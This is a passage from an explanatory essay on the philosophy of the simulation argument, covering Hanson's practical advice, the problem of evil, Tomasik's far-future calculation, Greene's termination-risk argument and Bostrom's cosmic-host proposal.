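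Even if simulations of a single conscious person exist, you are probably not in one unless they vastly outnumber ancestor-simulations. Each contains one person, while an ancestor-simulation contains roughly 100 billion. Bostrom therefore calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion single-person simulations for each ancestor-simulation before most simulated people were in them. For selective simulations with 1,000 conscious people each, the ratio would be 100 million to one.

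Single-person simulations would not contain most simulated people just because each one needs less computing power than an ancestor-simulation. On Bostrom's estimates, nearly all the computing power for an ancestor-simulation goes to simulating brains. The same computing power could therefore run at most 100 billion single-person simulations, and only if the surroundings and all the other people in them needed none. Bostrom calls those other people "shadow-people" and says it isn't clear how much less computing power they would need than real people. If they needed any, single-person simulations would produce fewer conscious people for the same computing power, so they could contain the majority only if simulators devoted more computing power to them in total.

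Bostrom also doubts that anything could behave exactly like a human without having experiences. If that is impossible, so is a convincing selective simulation in which the other people must behave fully like humans.

However, his figure counts all simulated people, and your credence should depend on those who share your evidence. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 billion people in an ancestor-simulation have read about the simulation argument, and that every single-person simulation simulates such a reader. A reader would then be equally likely to be in either kind of simulation if there were only 10 million single-person simulations for each ancestor-simulation, not 100 billion.

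For someone whose position is unique, the number can fall to one. Each ancestor-simulation contains only one richest person in the world, for example, so a single extra simulation about that person contains just as many people in that position. Bostrom discusses this under the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" He thinks simulators might take a special interest in exceptional people, which would give them an additional reason to believe they are simulated, but he calls this reasoning murky. Turchin and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how special they are, and advise being sceptical that one is special unless an independent measure, such as extreme wealth, supports it.

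### Hanson's advice

Hanson argues that even a small probability of being simulated should affect what you do. A rational decision takes into account all the worlds you might be in, weighted by their probabilities, and some actions have different consequences in a simulation. From his analogy with present-day simulations, he derives several pieces of advice:

- If many simulations end early, live more for today.
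- If many of the people around you may be fakes, care less about how your actions affect the rest of the world.
- If simulators prefer worlds that resemble their own history, make your world look likely to become rich, as theirs did.
- If they are interested in pivotal events, try to take part in some.
- If they want entertainment, be entertaining.
- If they sometimes play famous people, keep the famous people around you happy.
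- If they like to judge, live a life they would praise.

Hal Finney (2001), replying on a mailing list, called Hanson's essay "a bit 'iffy'" and counted 21 ifs in the version he read. Hanson's answer quotes Finney's objection that everything depends on the desires and motivations of whoever runs the simulations.

Other people on the list described goals that would change the advice. Robert Bradbury asked Hanson whether the purpose might be to find out how many ways civilisations can "crash and burn". A simulator with that purpose would find a world heading for ruin as useful as one that was getting richer. Mark Walker pointed out that experimenters might want to observe people who are unaware of the simulation, and might end any simulation whose inhabitants catch on. In that case we ought to behave as if we were not simulated.

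Bostrom's reply (2001) also counts against trying to make the world look rich. He thought it quite likely that simulators often end simulations that come to need a lot of computing power, which happens when the inhabitants become posthuman. Simulators could therefore end a world sooner if it looked about to become rich.

Some of the advice is contradictory even without these additional goals. Hanson suggests being outrageous or violent for drama, but also living a praiseworthy life. Caring less about other people seems unlikely to earn praise, and if those people are real, the mistake harms them.

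The case for living for today is stronger, because it requires only that many simulations be short, whatever the simulators want. But Bostrom notes that simulators who end a civilisation need not end the lives of the people in it, and might give them an afterlife. Someone who expects to be rewarded there has a reason to plan ahead.

Bostrom concludes that Hanson's considerations may be sound, but are weak and partly offset or outweighed by other considerations. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals, which you should also do if you are not simulated.

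The earlier example shows how weak such a consideration can be. Suppose your credence in being simulated is 0.2. Your credence that an entertainer is simulating you is then 0.2 × 0.0037, or about 0.0007. If being dramatic would persuade an entertainer to give you ten more years of life, the expected gain is less than three days.

Weighting goals by the number of observers also favours simulators who create many people, and such simulators have little reason to care how any one person behaves. The online essay *Don’t Fear The Simulators* expects each simulating civilisation to run thousands or millions of universes. It argues that simulators with a reason to keep us running are unlikely to stop because of anything we do. By the same reasoning, we probably can't do much to please them either.

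### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God, because belief would bring an infinite reward if God exists, and even a small probability of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The *many-gods objection* is that other possible gods might reward other conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

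Walker's experimenters are rather like the perverse master, and so is a historian who wants a faithful rerun and discards any simulation in which people start performing for an audience. In the example, historians created about 15 times as many observers with your evidence as entertainers did. If being dramatic gains you ten years from an entertainer but loses you about eight months with a historian, the two effects cancel in expectation. Such a historian is plausible, since scientists routinely discard contaminated samples.

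Defenders of Pascal's wager sometimes try to consider only traditional gods, or only the simplest ones. Saka (2001) rejects these attempts in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*. Hanson similarly considers only our descendants as possible simulators and assumes that their tastes will broadly resemble ours. He acknowledges that their mix of motives will differ from ours in ways we can't anticipate, but thinks our motives are still a rough guide to theirs.

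The objection is less decisive against Hanson than against Pascal, because the rewards Hanson considers are finite. If rewards are infinite, a god with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing offers the same infinite expected reward as a god with a one-in-two chance. With finite rewards, the more probable simulators matter more, and the effects of their different goals on your decisions would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Hanson says his advice holds only to the extent that the possible simulations, on average, give you reason to change your decisions in the same direction.

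But the direction of that average depends on s_g and n_g. Their values could imply that someone should be more entertaining or less, and if she doesn't know them, it's sensible to give the matter little weight. Bostrom says that the simulation hypothesis should change most of our other beliefs only slightly, and that the less we trust ourselves to understand posthumans, the smaller the change should be. He thinks ordinary scientific study of our world is the best guide to how simulators have set it up.

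## Suffering, and living at an unusual time, as clues to simulators' goals

Our world contains a great deal of suffering, and we seem to live shortly before a turning point in its history. Both features might be evidence about the world's simulators, if it has any. To use them this way, we need to compare how probable each feature is in base reality and under each goal that simulators might have.

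### Suffering and the moral circle

The traditional *problem of evil* is the argument that a perfectly good, all-knowing, all-powerful God would prevent suffering, so the suffering we see is evidence that no such God exists. *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) applies this argument to simulators. They would know almost everything that happened in their simulation, because one they couldn't inspect would be useless for research or entertainment. They could also change almost anything in it, because they wrote the software. So if they let people suffer, they must not care enough to stop it.

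Facal thinks that simulators probably would care. His argument has three premises:

1. Only cooperative civilisations can build simulations.
2. Such civilisations become benevolent and expand their *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests they take into account, probably until it includes conscious simulated people.
3. Benevolent simulators would probably not inflict widespread suffering.

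Since our world contains widespread suffering, he concludes that it is probably not a simulation.

Facal supports the second premise by arguing that people cannot keep cooperating if they treat one another badly, so cooperative species must evolve some altruism. He cites Michael Tomasello's suggestion that when a growing tribe splits, members of each half keep treating the other well, which extends their goodwill beyond their immediate partners. Human history seems to fit this, since over roughly the past 300 years many countries have abolished slavery and torture, given women the vote and begun to protect animals.

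This evidence comes from a single species. Whatever runs the simulation may also not share the values of the civilisation that produced it, because people could cooperate for thousands of years and then build an AI that has none of their concern for others and so is indifferent to suffering. *Our Reality*, the essay that attributes our world to a superintelligent AI forecasting its rivals, relies on this possibility.

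In base reality, suffering is practically certain, since natural selection favours animals that feel pain when they are injured. Suppose that for each unsimulated person there are 1,000 simulated ones, and that benevolent simulators created 990 of them in worlds with almost no suffering, while other simulators created the remaining ten in worlds like ours. Taking suffering into account then lowers the odds that you are simulated from 1,000:1 to 10:1, and the probability from 0.999 to about 0.91. Suffering can therefore be strong evidence against the hypothesis and still leave it probable, because a small minority of simulators can create most of the people who suffer as we do.

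Benevolent simulators might instead create nobody. There would then be fewer simulated people, a possibility Bostrom's second claim already covers, and the suffering we observe would not be further evidence against our being simulated. Chalmers's estimate of a 25% chance that we are simulated already takes into account that simulators may avoid creating conscious people. Someone who accepts that estimate and then lowers it because people suffer would be counting the same consideration twice.

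Facal considers several other explanations of why simulators might allow suffering. They might set the initial conditions and never intervene, or one malevolent person might be acting alone. The simulation might run so fast that a thousand years here take a second there, so nobody has had time to stop it. Or the simulators might learn something from our suffering, such as how to prevent a pandemic, that does more good in their world than harm in ours. Facal answers that decent simulators would build in an automatic stop, though he accepts that our suffering may not have reached the level that triggers it. He adds that one person would lack the resources to simulate a universe, and that researchers could use simulated people without feelings. He also argues that each explanation adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable.

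Each detailed version is less probable than the bare hypothesis, but it may be quite probable that one of them is true. To find the probability of suffering if we are simulated, we have to add up what all of these explanations contribute, including any that nobody has thought of. Facal's point about resources also seems weak, because by Bostrom's estimates one planet-sized computer would be more than enough for an ancestor-simulation.

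A kind simulator might think our lives worth creating even though we suffer, because most people are still glad to be alive. HedWeb's *Objections*, a defence of the idea that our descendants will abolish suffering, replies that the computing power used to simulate a world like ours could have been used to simulate a paradise instead. This is convincing if the simulator only wants there to be happy lives, but less so if she wants to bring back particular people or find out what happened to them.

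The same page points out that running an ancestor-simulation sounds reasonable until we describe it as re-creating Auschwitz, slavery and child abuse. It argues that posthumans would probably find the idea abhorrent, because their greater intelligence would include far more empathy than we have. It adds that if their motives are instead beyond our understanding, we have no reason to expect them to run ancestor-simulations at all. It concludes that suffering is strong evidence that our descendants will never run simulations with conscious inhabitants. Even if this argument is right about our descendants, it doesn't apply if the simulator is an indifferent machine.

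Suffering may therefore be better evidence about who is simulating us than about whether anyone is. Suppose that human historians and machines indifferent to suffering would have created equal numbers of people like us, but moral scruples stop nine in ten of the historians. If we are simulated, the odds that a machine is responsible then rise from even to 10 to 1. *Our Reality* similarly treats suffering as some evidence against ancestor-simulations and entertainment.

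### Simulators as an explanation of natural evil

Some religious philosophers use simulators to explain suffering. A *theodicy* explains why a good God would allow evil. A common one is that free will is valuable, so God lets people do wrong. This may account for murder, but not for *natural evils* such as earthquakes and childhood cancer. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) describes a family of theodicies that blame natural evils on free creatures, such as the first humans, fallen angels or simulators.

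Dainton (2018), in *Natural evil*, defends the version with simulators. In this version, God made base reality, which may contain little or no natural evil. Its inhabitants then freely chose to build our world, and since they were neither all-knowing nor perfectly good, they gave it earthquakes and disease. Dainton blames the designers of our world for its suffering, just as he blames the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* games for their violence.

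Dustin Crummett defends the same solution. One advantage is that it doesn't conflict with science. If the sins of the first humans caused natural evil, it is hard to see why animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. But simulators could have chosen the laws under which those animals evolved.

Dainton argues that natural evil greatly strengthens the simulation argument for someone who is certain that God exists. If she has no better explanation for such evil, she should be almost certain that she is simulated, even if she doubts that our descendants will run many simulations.

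Dainton and Facal draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they make different assumptions about base reality. Suppose a theist has a credence of 0.1 that we are simulated, and gives natural evil a probability of 0.5 in a simulation but only 0.01 in a world that God made directly. Natural evil should raise her credence to about 0.85. An atheist who also gives natural evil a probability of 0.5 in a simulation, but thinks it practically certain in base reality, should lower hers from 0.1 to about 0.05. A theist with doubts could also become less confident that God exists.

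Someone might object that a good God would never allow technology that could create whole worlds of suffering. Dainton answers that the laws of nature already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated worlds may be pleasant.

Dainton's solution implies little about what the simulators want. He suggests research as a motive, because perhaps only an all-knowing being could predict how a complex world will develop without building it and watching. He also suggests amusement and art. But if base reality has far less natural evil than our world, our world is not a faithful copy of it. Dainton wonders whether our simulators are experimenting to find out how a world much like ours could contain less natural evil.

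According to Facal, Bostrom has also suggested that the simulators might have given us false memories of pain, so that the evils we remember never happened. Nobody in pain can believe that all pain is a false memory. Facal adds that remembering pain can itself hurt, and that it is hard to see why simulators would implant such memories. A kind simulator studying history might do so because people who remember a famine behave differently from people who don't, and false memories would let her reproduce that behaviour without making anyone starve. But false memories on this scale would also cast doubt on the evidence behind the simulation argument.

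### Extraordinary people

Bostrom thinks simulators might take a special interest in exceptional people. He imagines one who is astonished at being who she is, since the odds against it seem to be a billion to one. If simulators ran many selective simulations in which only such people were conscious, people like her would have a disproportionate share of all human experience.

Being in an unusual position, such as being the world's most influential person, is evidence of being simulated only if simulators create extra people in that position. Someone has to be the most influential, just as someone wins the lottery, and the winner's surprise isn't evidence that the draw was rigged. Suppose there are ten ancestor-simulations for each unsimulated history, and each includes everyone as a conscious person. Then the odds that the most influential person is simulated are 10 to 1, the same as for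 everyone else. If simulators also run 990 simulations for each unsimulated history in which only she is conscious, her odds rise to 1,000 to 1 while everyone else's stay at 10 to 1.

An obscure life can also be evidence about simulators' goals. *Our Reality* points out that people who play video games about the past spend more time as kings than as peasants. If simulators made our world so that customers could play exciting roles in it, most of its conscious inhabitants should have more exciting lives than the essay's readers do. Sam Altman and Elon Musk do have exciting lives, so the essay says they should be less confident that a forecasting machine is simulating them.

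### The period before superintelligence

*Our Reality* applies similar reasoning to our place in history. If the arrival of superintelligent AI will be the most important event ever, it seems strange that we live so close to it. The essay's explanation is that the forecasting AI simulates the years before various civilisations build their own superintelligent AIs, so most conscious people would live in such years.

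The essay explains other facts in the same way. The simulator would run more simulations of civilisations like ours that appear early in cosmic history, because an AI that arises early has time to occupy more of the universe and is a more important rival. It would also run more simulations of reckless species, because they could build almost any kind of AI. A few runs are enough to learn what a species will build if it is wise enough to build only AIs that share its values. Pollsters have a similar reason to question more people in groups whose votes vary widely.

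But every civilisation that builds a superintelligence has people who live just before it, whether or not anyone simulates them. Living now is also not especially rare among humans so far, since about 8 billion of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived are alive today. If you reason as if you were drawn at random from all of them, the probability of living now is about 0.08 in base reality. In a simulation that covers only the present period, it is 1. Living now would then favour such a simulation over base reality by about 12 to 1, which would raise a credence of 0.2 in the simulation to about 0.76.

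Living now seems much more surprising if you compare yourself with the trillions of people who may live later, but that comparison relies on the doomsday argument's stronger premise. If you compare yourself only with people who live at times like ours, your position in history provides no separate evidence, and the odds that you are simulated depend on how many of those people are.

### Tomasik's argument about the far future

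Our place in history also matters to people who want to do as much good as possible. If humanity spreads through space, the future could contain about 10^52 people, and the few billion alive now may be able to influence all their lives. Some altruists conclude that the short-term effects of their actions hardly matter in comparison. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) replies that most copies of us may live in fairly short simulations.

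Tomasik expects the period just before a civilisation colonises space to attract simulators, because it shapes everything that follows. He expects most such simulations to stop soon afterwards, because simulating a vast future would take too much computing power. Attempts to influence the far future achieve nothing in these simulations, but helping people and animals in the present does good in all of them, provided that the simulators made them conscious.

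To compare the two aims, let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an advanced civilisation's computers will produce. Let F be the fraction of N that consists of simulations of planets close to colonising space. For each unit of experience on an unsimulated planet like ours there are then F × N/E units on simulated ones, so the probability that you are unsimulated is

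P = (E/N) / (E/N + F)

Trying to influence the far future has an expected value of P × N × T × D. T reflects how much more intense and controllable future experiences may be, and D is a discount for how hard it is to influence them reliably. Helping now has a value of E. The ratio of the first value to the second is therefore

T × D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik sets T at 10,000, D at one in a thousand and F at one in a million, and takes E/N to be perhaps less than 10^-30. With these values the ratio is about 10 million, so he still thinks the far future matters more. If nobody ran such simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10^31.

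The ratio depends heavily on F, the fraction of computing devoted to this period, which in turn depends on how much simulators care about the period. Tomasik admits that F could be close to 1 or below 10^-15. With his other figures, the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to more than 10^16.

The ratio also depends on whether you think of yourself as one person or as all of your copies. Suppose you are 99% confident that no such simulations exist. If you count yourself once, as under SSA, you are probably unsimulated and the ratio stays near 10^31. Tomasik prefers to count all of your copies, because they all make the same choice. The 1% chance of astronomically many copies then lowers the ratio to about a billion.

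### The same facts under opposed goals

The table gives rough judgements of how probable three observations are under different goals.

| | Suffering like ours | An obscure life | Living just before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | Almost certain | Very probable | About 8% |
| Copying all of history | Almost certain | Very probable | About 8% |
| Entertainment | Probable if customers like tragedy | Improbable if they play the famous | Probable if they like drama |
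| Forecasting rival AIs | Almost certain | Probable if bystanders are conscious | Almost certain |
| Creating happy lives | Very improbable | Probable | Unclear |

Suffering is clear evidence against only one of these goals, and other benevolent goals are consistent with it. A pandemic is about equally probable whether the simulator is an indifferent machine, an entertainer who likes disasters, or a group of kind researchers who want to learn how to prevent pandemics in their own world. Observing one would therefore hardly change the odds among the three, although their goals are very different.

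Some arguments also use opposite observations as evidence for the same goal. *Our Reality* treats the complexity of our world as a sign that a forecaster needed an accurate model, and the simplicity of its physical laws as a sign that the forecaster wanted to save computing power. The essay acknowledges the tension between these points. If we could observe exactly one of these features, they could not both be evidence for a forecaster, because a hypothesis that makes one more probable makes the other less probable.

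Even if we knew that our simulator was forecasting its rivals, we might not know whether it was friendly. One reader of *Our Reality* points out that an AI that shared its makers' values would want the same information as one that didn't. Another suggests that a benevolent AI could simulate in detail only the people who directly influence AI development, most of whom have happy lives, and fake most of the suffering elsewhere. Someone in severe pain would know that her pain was real, but she couldn't prove it to anyone else.

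## Goals that most simulators might share

Historians, entertainers and forecasters want different things from a simulation, but they all need computing power. So even if we can't tell which of them might be simulating us, we might still infer that any simulators we have would rather not waste it. Philosophers have proposed two kinds of goal that simulators might share: protecting their computers and results, and following norms common to advanced civilisations.

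### The cost of nested simulations

*Termination risk* is the chance that simulators will end a simulation because of what happens inside it. Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, develops Bostrom's suggestion that they may do this when its inhabitants are about to run simulations of their own, because the computers in base reality have to perform the computation for every level. Suppose one of those computers can run a billion histories, and the people in each history build an identical computer. To run all of this faithfully, the original machine would have to simulate a billion copies of itself, each simulating another billion.

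Greene calls this the *hanging problem*, because a program that had to simulate itself in this way would never finish. Programmers today usually stop such a program. Simulators could try to prevent the problem by ending each run just before its inhabitants switch on their own simulations, or by allowing only a fixed number of levels. Neither rule is reassuring for the people being simulated. A limit of ten levels doesn't help people on the tenth, and if we would write either rule into our simulations, our simulators may well have written it into ours.

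Simulators could alter the program instead, for example by making simulated computers fail or by making people lose interest in building them. Greene answers that this would spoil the simulation for many kinds of research. He calls this the *relevance problem*. Historians who wanted to know what caused the First World War would run a very large number of histories with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. If they changed the laws of physics or human psychology during those runs, they would learn little about their own past from the results.

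Even so, simulators could also limit the computing each simulation uses by giving it a fixed share of their processors' time. As its inhabitants built bigger computers, each simulated second would take longer to calculate, but nobody inside would notice, because their clocks and brains would slow down too. This wouldn't help if the simulation ran out of memory, or if the simulators needed the results soon. But the hanging problem doesn't by itself force them to terminate any simulation.

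Counting observers gives a stronger reason to expect termination. Suppose that simulating a civilisation's future, with its enormous computers, takes 99 times as much computing power as simulating its history up to that point. Simulators who stop early can then run 100 histories with the computing power needed for one that continues. If half of all simulators stop early and they all have the same amount of computing power, 100 of every 101 simulated people at our stage live in histories that will end early. This is true whatever the simulators' final goals are, provided that they use the computing power they save to run more histories. A historian who needs only ten runs would not have this reason to stop.

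In a 2006 paper that Thomas quotes, Jenkins concludes that simulations will probably end when the technology to create them first becomes widely available, and that planning beyond that date is futile. According to *The Simulation Argument*, he put the date at about 2050. But planning would be futile only if you were nearly certain that you are simulated. If you assign a probability of 0.2 to being simulated, and are sure that every simulated history ends in 2050, there is still a probability of 0.8 that plans for 2060 will matter.

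### Margaret's decision

Greene's central example is a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that simulates her own past. When run, the program creates a million simulations, each with different starting conditions and chance events. The simulations take a few seconds, and the Margarets inside can't tell them from base reality. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run the program. Otherwise it simulates the rest of her natural life.

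Margaret must decide whether to run the program. Greene gives a value of 1 to running it in base reality, where she sees the results, and −1 to running it in a simulation, where doing so kills her. Not running it has a value of 0 in either case. He deliberately makes the results as valuable as death is bad, which is a generous assumption in favor of running it.

Margaret can work out that the unsimulated Margaret finished the program. Either she is that Margaret and has just finished it, or she is simulated, and the unsimulated Margaret had to finish it to simulate her. So there are simulated Margarets unless the unsimulated one decides not to run it. But all the Margarets have similar evidence and reasons, so the unsimulated one probably makes the same choice as this Margaret. This Margaret is therefore almost certainly one of the million simulated ones if she runs the program, and probably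 the unsimulated one if she doesn't.

*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that has the highest expected value, given that she performs it. If all the Margarets choose alike, the expected value of running the program is

1/1,000,001 × 1 + 1,000,000/1,000,001 × (−1), or about −1

Refraining has an expected value of 0, so Margaret should refrain.

*Causal decision theory* tells her to consider only what her act would bring about. Her choice can't affect whether she is simulated, so she has to use whatever credence she has in that while deliberating. Let q be her credence that she will run the program, and suppose she has the same credence that the unsimulated Margaret does so. Under SSA, with only Margarets who face this decision in the reference class, her credence in being simulated is then almost exactly q. The expected value of running the program is about

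(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

When q is 0.1, the expected value is 0.8, so she has a reason to run the program. But as she becomes inclined to run it, q rises. When q reaches 0.9, the expected value is −0.8, so she has a reason not to run it, and q falls again. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce hold that causal decision theory gives no straightforward recommendation in such cases. Greene thinks that running the program is intuitively irrational, and that a theory that doesn't imply this has a problem.

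The instability almost disappears under SIA, which gives a million times as much weight to a world with a million extra Margarets. She is then more likely than not to be simulated whenever q is above one in a million. So she has a reason to refrain unless she is already almost certain that she will refrain.

Greene also concludes that if Margaret expects to refrain from using the program, for reasons that the unsimulated Margaret would share, she should believe that she is not simulated. And if she isn't going to use the program, she had no good reason to write it. He suggests that we too should believe that we live in base reality, and refrain from creating ancestor-simulations if we ever get the chance.

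### From Margaret to civilisations

Margaret knows that running her program in a simulation would kill her, whereas we don't know what our simulators would do. Greene replies that the harm of our world ending would be many times greater than the benefit of running our simulations. If it were 1,000 times greater, a civilisation ought not to run them whenever the probability of termination was more than about one in 1,000. He compares this with the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety review had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the world, the physicists would have needed extraordinary benefits to justify switching it on.

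Greene argues that this reasoning doesn't make every new technology too dangerous. Our simulators have to provide the computing power for everything we build, but technologies other than simulations make limited demands. A huge machine that proves theorems needs a large but predictable amount of computing, while simulations within simulations multiply without limit unless somebody stops them.

A more serious difference is that Margaret's simulators are earlier versions of herself, while ours may be nothing like us. They may be reckless, or not mind being terminated. Our decision to refrain would then be only weak evidence that they had refrained. Greene accepts this possibility, but points out that it doesn't give us more reason to run simulations. We would be less confident of being unsimulated if we refrained, so refraining would be even more sensible.

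This reply preserves his advice but weakens his conclusion about belief. The less our choices are correlated with our simulators' choices, the less we can infer from our caution about whether they exist. Margaret can infer that she is unsimulated because her simulator would be Margaret. We could make the same inference only if most of those able to simulate people like us would reason as we do.

### Whether every civilisation would abstain

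Bostrom's second claim, that mature civilisations run hardly any ancestor-simulations, is true if most of them choose not to simulate conscious people. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that any civilisation that doesn't know it is in base reality has a strong reason to make that choice, because simulating conscious people could lead its own simulators to shut it down. On this argument, the possibility that we are simulated makes it less likely that we are.

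A civilisation could create this risk even if its own simulations didn't overload the computers. If it creates people like its own members, some of them will probably want to create simulations too, and so will some of the people they create. Sooner or later, one of these simulations could exhaust the computing power in base reality. Before that happens, somebody at an intermediate level might terminate the simulations nested within their world in self-defence, as we might if our simulated people started building simulations. Finding that simulations seem to need little computing power wouldn't be reassuring either because, as Birch argued, we may not be able to infer much about our simulators' computers from the ones we see.

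One objection is that civilisations do not reliably avoid threats to their survival, as nuclear weapons and climate change show. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* replies that these are collective action problems. A country that disarms or cuts its emissions alone may lose out to its rivals, whereas anyone who refrains from running a simulation protects herself.

But if one person's simulation can end the whole world, that person bears only a tiny part of the expected harm. Suppose a billionaire would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death to meet a simulation of his dead wife. His choice may be reasonable for him, but it also imposes the risk on ten billion other people, for an expected million deaths. A civilisation would have to stop every such person to keep everyone safe.

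A few exceptions would defeat the argument, as Bostrom points out in his reply to it. If one civilisation in a hundred matures, and only one in a million of these ignores the risk and runs a trillion histories, there are 0.01 × 0.000001 × 1 trillion = 10,000 simulated histories for each unsimulated one.

If almost no civilisations ran simulations, few would be simulated, and any that knew this would have little reason to fear termination. Suppose again that termination is 1,000 times as bad as running simulations is good, and that every simulated civilisation that runs them is terminated. A civilisation that reasons causally should then run simulations if it puts the probability that it is simulated below about 0.001. If enough civilisations did so, the share that are simulated would rise to about that level and stop there. Fear of termination could therefore keep the share low among civilisations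 that face the decision, but not at zero, unless they reason evidentially and abstain together.

The deterrent also depends on when simulators end their simulations. The threat of termination works only if some simulators wait until their inhabitants are ready to run ancestor-simulations of their own. If all simulators ended theirs decades earlier, any civilisation that reached that point could conclude that it was unsimulated and go ahead safely, even though nearly everyone at our stage might still be simulated.

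Most simulated civilisations could fail to run simulations even if none of them chose to hold back. Thomas, who credits the point to Lewis, imagines that people in base reality create 100 worlds, that people in each of these create another 100, and that the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 (about 99%) contain no simulations. The reason may be that no computing power was left, rather than that the people in them were afraid to run any.

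### Discovery as a reason for termination

Greene also gives a reason for Mark Walker's suggestion that experimenters might end a simulation whose inhabitants discover they are simulated. That discovery could not happen in base reality, so if it changed the course of events, the simulation would stop being a good guide to how unsimulated people behave. He therefore warns against experiments that look for physical signs of a simulation, such as an unusual pattern in high-energy cosmic rays. Philosophical arguments about simulations are safer, because unsimulated people would think of them too.

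He compares these experiments to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A failed experiment would be only weak evidence that we are not simulated, and a successful one might end the world before we could use the answer.

Even a small risk could matter by Greene's standard. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you are simulated, an experiment has a 1% chance of success if you are, and a success has a 10% chance of leading to termination. The probability of ending the world is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. This is 20 times the 0.001% in the collider comparison.

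In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) reply with a series of arguments, most of which are meant to work even if the earlier ones fail. They first question whether our simulators live in base reality. If there is only one simulated level, our simulators must live in base reality. If there are two and we are equally likely to be on either, the chance is 50%, and it falls as more levels are added. Simulators who suspect that they are simulated themselves might be very interested in what happens when people find out they are in a simulation, and might even terminate simulations in which nobody seems likely to find out.

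Giving each level equal probability is hard to justify, since the levels may contain very different numbers of people. In Thomas's example, 10,000 of the 10,100 simulated worlds are on the second level. If every world has the same population, the chance that our simulators live in base reality is about 1%, which helps Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's argument. If populations shrink sharply at each level, as Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect, most simulated people are on the first level, so their simulators live in base reality.

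Braddon-Mitchell and Latham next argue that the discovery would change very little. Climate change, wars and pandemics would be just as pressing, and few people would choose a different career. Many people already believe that an intelligent being made the world. A historian studying the causes of wars could therefore keep using a simulation whose physicists had made the discovery.

Suppose, however, that the discovery did change history. Unsimulated people could also come to believe that they were simulated, because of a faulty instrument or a mistaken theory. Simulators might want to know what would happen then, and they could find out by watching simulated people make the discovery, provided that people react the same way to a real discovery as to a mistaken one. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham see no reason to think simulators would find this question less interesting than any other about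 how history could have gone.

This seems right for one or two runs, but not for a whole research programme. If the researchers want to know how the First World War affected the next two centuries, it's a problem if the same physics result interrupts most of their histories in the 21st. But instead of terminating us, they could use Bostrom's remedy for anomalies, and edit the physicists' memories or rerun the experiment with a different result. Greene's relevance problem doesn't count against this change, because the change would make the simulation more like unsimulated history. Competent researchers would probably have removed the telltale pattern before the first run.

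Greene denies that his warning is a version of Pascal's wager, because it involves only finite losses and a specific hypothesis whose probability we can discuss. As with Hanson's advice, though, opposite risks could cancel out. Simulators might terminate us for discovering that we are simulated, but they might also terminate us for failing to, so we need some reason to think the first is more likely. Greene thinks it is, because studying ordinary history seems a more common purpose for simulations than studying such discoveries. This makes his warning more plausible than an arbitrary guess about what would anger a simulator, but the danger is smaller than it first appears if researchers can correct their simulations so easily.

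### The cosmic host

Saving computing power is compatible with almost any attitude towards us. In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether we might also guess some of the standards by which simulators and other powerful beings judge conduct. He uses *cosmic host* for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could include simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, or a god.

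Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If we are simulated, we have at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories imply a vast number of other universes, and many religions include at least one powerful god. SIA also supports the idea, since it gives more weight to worlds with many observers. We might also create members of the host by building superintelligent AIs.

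The host may care about what happens in places it doesn't control. Even a simulator, who could presumably change anything in our world, might have reasons not to. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will one day take over the family farm, but who might refuse to inject a serum that guaranteed it, even if doing so were legal, out of respect for the child's freedom. The lack of intervention in our world therefore doesn't show that nobody cares what we do.

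Members of the host could want very different things and still have norms in common. Bostrom suggests several ways this might come about:

- Civilisations with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might gradually come to hold similar values.
- Those that meet might develop rules for dealing with one another, as human societies have.
- Those that can never meet might predict one another's choices, and each might cooperate on condition that the others would.

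Even enemies can want the same rule. Two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

Bostrom thinks it would be prudent to respect such norms, because the host may be able to affect our interests. He thinks we would also have moral reasons to respect them. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open, you have a reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. The host's opinions might also be a better guide to ethics than ours, since its members know far more about almost everything else. On some views, morality may consist partly of norms like these.

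Bostrom guesses at some fairly modest norms. A good "cosmic citizen" would cooperate, respect the preferences of other members of the cosmic host, contribute something to their welfare, and not push its own aims too hard. If members were in conflict, it would try to help them make peace. Bostrom leaves open how much influence each member should have. It could depend on population, energy or power, or each civilisation could have one vote. He says only that we shouldn't insist on the arrangement we find fairest.

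These guesses are plausible because almost any group would want its newcomers to behave this way, whatever its members' final goals. For the same reason, we can infer little from them about what a simulator wants from her simulation. Scientists who are always honest and helpful to one another may still experiment on mice. Similarly, a forecaster and a historian could both be excellent cosmic citizens and still treat the people they simulate purely as data.

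### Doubts about shared norms

An online critique from 2026 divides the proposal into five assumptions that build on one another. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense we would recognise. They must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about events on a cosmic scale. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If, for illustration, each assumption had a probability of 0.7 given that the earlier ones were true, the probability that all five were true would be about 0.17.

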